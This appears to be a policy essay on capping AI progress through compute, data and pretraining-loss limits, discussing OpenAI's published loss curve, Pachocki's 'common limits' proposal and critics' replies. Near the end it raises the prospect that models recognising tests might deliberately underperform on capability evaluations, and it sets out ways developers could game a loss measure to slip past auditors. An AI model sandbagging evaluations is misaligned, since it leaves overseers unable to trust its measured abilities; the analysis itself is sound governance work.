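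One remedy is to count spending as well as compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the technical costs and compute that go into developing a model, so that developers cannot leave out inconvenient activities. The cost of purchased data would then be counted, even if the supplier's compute was not. SB 27 is much looser, because it lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power and requires no independent check of the reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap would start.

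Inspecting the data directly, as the annotated treaty allows, would avoid the need to trace every chip. Reading a dataset of 1.7 trillion tokens would take one person over 40,000 working years at 250 words a minute, so inspectors would read a random sample instead. A few thousand documents would give a good estimate of how much of the text models had written, if inspectors could recognise such text. Recognising it is the main obstacle, because a developer could have people edit the text lightly or ask the model for ordinary-looking prose. Much of the public web now contains text that models wrote, so even an honest developer might not know how much its dataset includes.

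The third objection is that a country restricting its own developers would lose to rivals that don't. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, and calls for keeping export controls in place. Lifland doubts the lead is long enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China, and he would pause American research immediately to show that the United States was serious.

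Data is also harder than compute to restrict through export controls. A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival, but it has no comparable way to stop the rival from cleaning and rewriting its own text. Lifland and colleagues point out that an American slowdown would still affect Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This benefit would last as long as Chinese developers depend on American models.

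Waiting periods could weaken that benefit. Under SB 27, a developer could sell access to a new model during the wait but could not use the model for its own research. Lifland and colleagues worry that start-ups could immediately do AI research with the new model, and that the results would get back to the large developers. A foreign competitor could also pay for access and train on the model's answers while the model's developer had to wait. A rule that also covered outside customers would prevent both problems, but it would also delay every commercial release.

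### Limiting the data itself

None of these designs directly restricts data refinement. The annotated treaty would hinder the invention of better methods, the cap would limit the compute available for applying them, and the waits would keep the newest model from being used for refinement. Under any of them, a developer could keep refining data with known methods, older models and its permitted compute, and could train on as much of that data as it liked.

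A direct limit would instead restrict what a model may learn from. Regulators could, for example, publish a list of approved datasets and refuse any large training run that used others. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints of files, as annawang proposes for weights, so they would not have to recognise model-written text. This would keep R, the refinement of training data, nearly constant in pretraining. But unless regulators kept approving additions, models could not learn about new events, and companies could not train models on their own records. For each addition, regulators would again have to decide what counts as refinement.

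Reinforcement learning would need a separate rule, since the model writes its training data during the run and no one can fingerprint it beforehand. Regulators could approve a list of problems and checkers, but the solutions would still improve with more attempts, so regulators would also have to limit the number of attempts, which is a limit on compute. Even the list of datasets would apply only where inspectors could see the training run. To stop a nine-day distillation run on a single H100, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips, which the annotated treaty does not cover.

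## Limiting a measured result instead of the inputs

Regulators who limit inputs have to recognise refined data and guess how quickly methods will improve. They could avoid both tasks by limiting a measured result of training instead. The leading candidate is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it was not trained on, because more compute, better data and better methods can all lower it.

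Suppose that loss falls with effective compute as

L = E + k × (m × C)^(−p)

where C is physical compute, m is the compute multiplier, E is the floor, and k and p are constants. A cap that holds L at some value L* also fixes

m × C = (k / (L* − E))^(1/p)

so a developer at the cap has to offset any gain in m with an equal cut in C. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a well-planned run of 10²⁴ FLOP reaches a loss of 1.960. If better data then tripled m, a developer under a cap of 1.960 would have to stop at about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

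A compute cap that falls each year is meant to achieve the same result, but regulators have to set its schedule in advance, and estimates of how fast m grows range from threefold to twentyfold a year. Under a loss cap, regulators would not need to know m, or whether a gain came from cleaner text or a new network design. Developers also track loss throughout training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit, whereas they can test what a finished model does only after training.

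### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its pretrained models, starting with GPT-3.5. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from the article by Pachocki. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they are averages of natural logarithms, so they convert directly into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the token that came next:

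| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These small-looking differences matter because a model makes a prediction for every token it writes, and the average includes large gains on the few tokens that are hard to predict. The figures also don't measure what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

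METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

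At the older rate, moving from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take 2.7 to 3.6 years. At the newer rate it would take five or six months, which fits his remark that another avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

The older rate is a rough average. Over the three and a quarter years before the break, 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.07, which is less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. After GPT-4, OpenAI's loss changed little until 2026, except for GPT-4.5, a much larger model. A long flat stretch followed by a steep fall therefore describes the curve better than two steady trends.

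### Why loss fell faster in 2026

AI-assisted research could explain the change, though it explains the later part of the fall better than the start. METR credits AI with most of the recent acceleration it found at Anthropic, and OpenAI's coding models used a rapidly growing share of its research compute in the first half of 2026. But OpenAI must have trained the first models after the break before most of that growth.

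The pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it had a new pretrained model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, while outside estimates for a very large training run are three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research, and then use its spare compute for one or more larger runs. gw does not insist that this happened but treats it as the default explanation.

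The curve gives gw some support. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-5.5, from 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, from early 2025. So part of the fall in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a larger model.

Better data could also have contributed. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix. OpenAI's test text is code, so training on more code would lower a model's loss on this test even if the model did not improve at anything else.

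The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could explain part of the flat stretch before 2026. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with about twice as many distinct tokens. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would contain more text, and a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change would hide more than two years of progress at the older rate, but it could not produce the later steep fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

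The curve shows only loss and date, so these causes can't be separated from it. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs, but the rest could come from either data or methods. To separate those two, OpenAI would have to train an old design on new data and a new design on old data, as Patel and Han did with small models.

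Outsiders also can't calculate the increase in effective compute from the fall in loss, because nobody knows the floor for this text. Suppose effective compute reduces the loss above the floor at the rate Besiroglu and colleagues found for web text. If the floor is 0.4, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.6, it takes about 41 times as much. In either case, the increase could have come entirely from chips, entirely from better data, or from any mixture of the two.

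A compute cap could have prevented the fall if delayed scaling caused it, but could have prevented much less of it if better data was the cause. A cap on loss would have stopped OpenAI at the same point on the curve in either case. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers limits on loss to limits on compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

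### Anthropic's curve and the capability scores

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in the article by Kaplan. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

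This comparison supports gw's explanation for much of the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve, since a company that had not neglected pretraining would have had less catching up to do. The explanation does not account for why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster, which could be due to AI assistance, better data or larger training runs.

Capability scores sped up in 2024 and show no matching break in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster. METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete began to rise 40% faster that October. As nostalgebraist found, the faster rise in the index came from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's capability scores sped up while its models' loss was barely changing.

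On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested as an explanation that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Loss measures each prediction separately, while a benchmark lets a model write thousands of tokens, find mistakes and try something else. Progress in this ability can raise benchmark scores even if loss hardly changes. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. It is compatible with OpenAI's statement that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity.

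If regulators had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023, it would have ruled out GPT-4.5. But o1, o3 and GPT-5.2 could probably have met it, even though reasoning models brought some of the largest gains of the period. A limit set today might restrain progress more, because pretraining is improving again, but that would depend on where developers expected the next gains.

### Pachocki's common limits

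Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to promise not to cross the first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write out. Once developers met the milestone, they would move on to a second limit, and so on.

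He does not give a number for the first limit, but he expects that as models enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70, current methods of checking their aims will work less well and models will more often recognise that someone is testing them. He also argues that a measure based on perplexity would work regardless of how much of the research AI systems did themselves.

This series of pauses would become a capability ceiling only if developers never reached a milestone and still kept their promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find out soon. If he is right, developers would have to stay below the first limit for a long time or accept weaker evidence.

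The proposal leaves much open. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself names:

- It is hard to compare loss between laboratories.
- Loss does not correspond to any particular test of what a model can do.
- Loss misses progress made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor.

They also point out that he doesn't say who would judge whether companies comply. Several OpenAI employees said soon after publication that the company was not making a specific proposal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the idea to the voluntary White House accord in which laboratories had agreed to develop safety standards.

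Larsen and colleagues worry little about the second and fourth difficulties because they think AI progress should slow down now, wherever the dangerous level lies. That reasoning works for a slowdown but not for a ceiling, because regulators who want to allow AI up to some level of capability and no further have to know which loss corresponds to that level.

### Comparing laboratories on the same text

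Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a shared limit than they are.

A small example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200 nats. One laboratory's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 320:

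| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second laboratory | 320 | 0.625 | 0.20 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the second laboratory would have to stop while the first could continue. Measuring loss per character removes the difference. OpenAI's employees replied that the adjustment is easy, and Ivanov made one when he compared open models from different developers. Davidmanheim accepts that the proposal allows for it, but he still objects that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting.

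Choosing the text is harder. Other companies cannot use a test made from OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares the code, and any company that has the test text can train on it. Larsen and colleagues think that an outside body could fairly easily make a dataset for testing every leading developer. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) set a precedent with *Paloma*, a public benchmark that measures how well language models predict text from 546 domains. They built it because most evaluations reported a single figure for a mixture of very different kinds of text. A regulator would need to keep its version secret or renew it often.

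The mix of test text matters especially for refined data, because better data can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting that text. Hugging Face's educational filter, for example, raised a model's MMLU score but made it worse at predicting ordinary web text. A regulator measuring loss on ordinary web text would have rated the model with the higher MMLU score as weaker.

So a loss cap restrains only the improvements in data that help a model predict the regulator's chosen text, whereas the formula at the start of this section assumes that it restrains all of them. Testing on many domains would reduce this gap, because gains in science and mathematics would then appear in their own scores. Regulators would have to set a separate limit for each domain, since a company could otherwise offset a better score on biology papers with a worse one on forum posts. They would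 also have to decide which domains indicate dangerous ability.

### Gaming the measure

Larsen and colleagues describe how a company could cheat by having a very capable model give the letter Z a probability of zero. The model's loss on any text containing that letter would be infinite, because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The company would appear to be far from the limit, but its model would be about as useful as before.

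An auditor would notice that trick, but smaller distortions could also be worthwhile. Suppose that a company made its model reserve 5% of the probability at every step for a meaningless token. Every real token would get 95% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by

−ln(0.95) ≈ 0.051

which is about four months of progress at OpenAI's rate since February 2026. After the test, the company could remove the meaningless token, scale the other probabilities back up, and have its original model again.

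Larsen and colleagues would send technical auditors to read a company's training code and datasets. The auditors could also briefly train the model to bring out any ability the company had hidden. This would expose the reserved token almost immediately. Other cases might have no clear answer. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, for reasons unrelated to the limit. It might also train on data that made ordinary predictions worse in a way that brief extra training could not easily undo.

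A company could also get round the limit by pretraining on ordinary text, having auditors measure the result, and only then training on its best refined data. If the rule applied only to pretraining, the company could call this later stage post-training. Auditors would have to repeat the test on the final model or decide where pretraining ends. Repeating the test is also complicated, because fine-tuning a model to be an assistant can make it worse at predicting raw text.

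Stein-Perlman thinks developers could easily raise perplexity without losing much of the ability they care about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, although he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst cases and the standard to improve over time. That seems reasonable for a few companies that want the agreement to work. But the auditors in this scheme read training data, and a limit on results might have made that kind of inspection unnecessary.

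### Kaplan's response and reinforcement learning

Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's openness and says he is eager to work on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, because researchers are so uncertain whether the systems' aims match human ones. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete regime would have to make up for.

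Reinforcement learning is the clearest example, since Kaplan reports that it greatly increased capability but hardly changed loss. A developer that had reached a cap on loss could therefore keep making its models more capable. If Ivanov's result for open models applies to the leading laboratories, such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. It could do harm if governments and companies treated a loss limit as sufficient and gave up on better measures. They think companies that had accepted one real standard could later extend it to post-training, and that this benefit is more likely than the harm and outweighs it. Pachocki also mentions "other measurements", which leaves room for such an extension.

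A ceiling could also limit the finished model's score on capability tests. Mowshowitz wrote a few days before Kaplan's article that Anthropic preferred evaluations of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. A limit on a capability index would cover gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as well as any benchmark gains from refined data. But a developer learns the score only after building the model, and users can raise it later with better tools. If models increasingly recognise tests, as Pachocki expects, some might also deliberately do badly on them, which would make their scores unreliable. Loss is less exposed to this problem because a pretrained model that only predicts text has fewer opportunities to do badly on purpose.

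Regulators could use both measures, with a limit on loss during pretraining and a limit on a capability score before release. Together these would cover most sources of progress without naming any input, but they would still depend on developers submitting their models honestly.

### Progress that builds up under the cap

A company that has reached a loss limit can keep looking for better data and methods, but it cannot use them to train a better base model. The unused improvements accumulate as an overhang, which Larsen and colleagues consider one of the proposal's main weaknesses.

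The multiplier gives an idea of how quickly a company could catch up once the limit ended. Suppose that a limit lasts two years, while methods improve threefold a year and the company enlarges the biggest run it could carry out fivefold a year. At the end it could use

3² × 5² = 225

times as much effective compute as the limit allows. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a single run of that size would remove 62% of the loss that remained above the floor. The true figure might be lower, because the company could not have tested its new methods at full scale while the limit held.

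Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If companies shift compute from capabilities research to other work, they can shift it back. If they have to wait before using a new model for research, they have a stronger model ready when the wait ends. Pachocki's proposal creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities would, because companies could still use their progress in post-training, but this also makes it a weak ceiling.

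A delay can also be worthwhile even if it creates an overhang. The delay does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Researchers who used two extra years to develop a reliable way to monitor AI systems would still have it even if capability then returned to its old trend within months. Regulators could also prevent a sudden release of the accumulated progress by raising the limit gradually or keeping it permanently.

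Larsen and colleagues support the proposal in its present form, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they rank it below other ways of slowing AI. They would favour it much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, and they have published a version that does. Stein-Perlman is less favourable. He considers any limit on the models a company may create a fundamentally bad way to slow progress, because the research continues, and he would rather cap the compute that companies use for that research.

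Adding research limits brings back the original problem. Better training data is one way to improve pretraining, so a rule that prevented an overhang would have to define which work on data counts as research. Regulators adopted a limit on a measured result partly to avoid that question.

### Which models would anyone measure?

A loss cap applies only to models that regulators know about. This is a small problem at first, when reaching the limit takes thousands of chips and only a few companies have them. But the formula fixes m × C, so the physical compute needed to reach the limit falls as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would need about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years, which is within reach of a small cluster.

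A loss cap adjusts itself for developers whose models regulators can test, but regulators would have no loss figure for a secret training run. To find secret runs, they would still have to track chips and keep lowering the size of cluster they watched, as they would under a falling compute cap. Someone who obtained a refined dataset could exceed the limit with even less hardware, so regulators would also want to know who held such data.

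For a few large laboratories that submit to honest audits, a limit on loss could replace separate limits on compute and data in pretraining. A ceiling would not have to limit both inputs in that setting, because developers could choose any mixture of them and still have to stop at the same measured level, at least for abilities that the test text covers. But a ceiling has to hold for everyone and for finished models, so regulators would still need to watch compute to find hidden training runs, read datasets to detect gaming of the test, and limit reinforcement learning by some other means.
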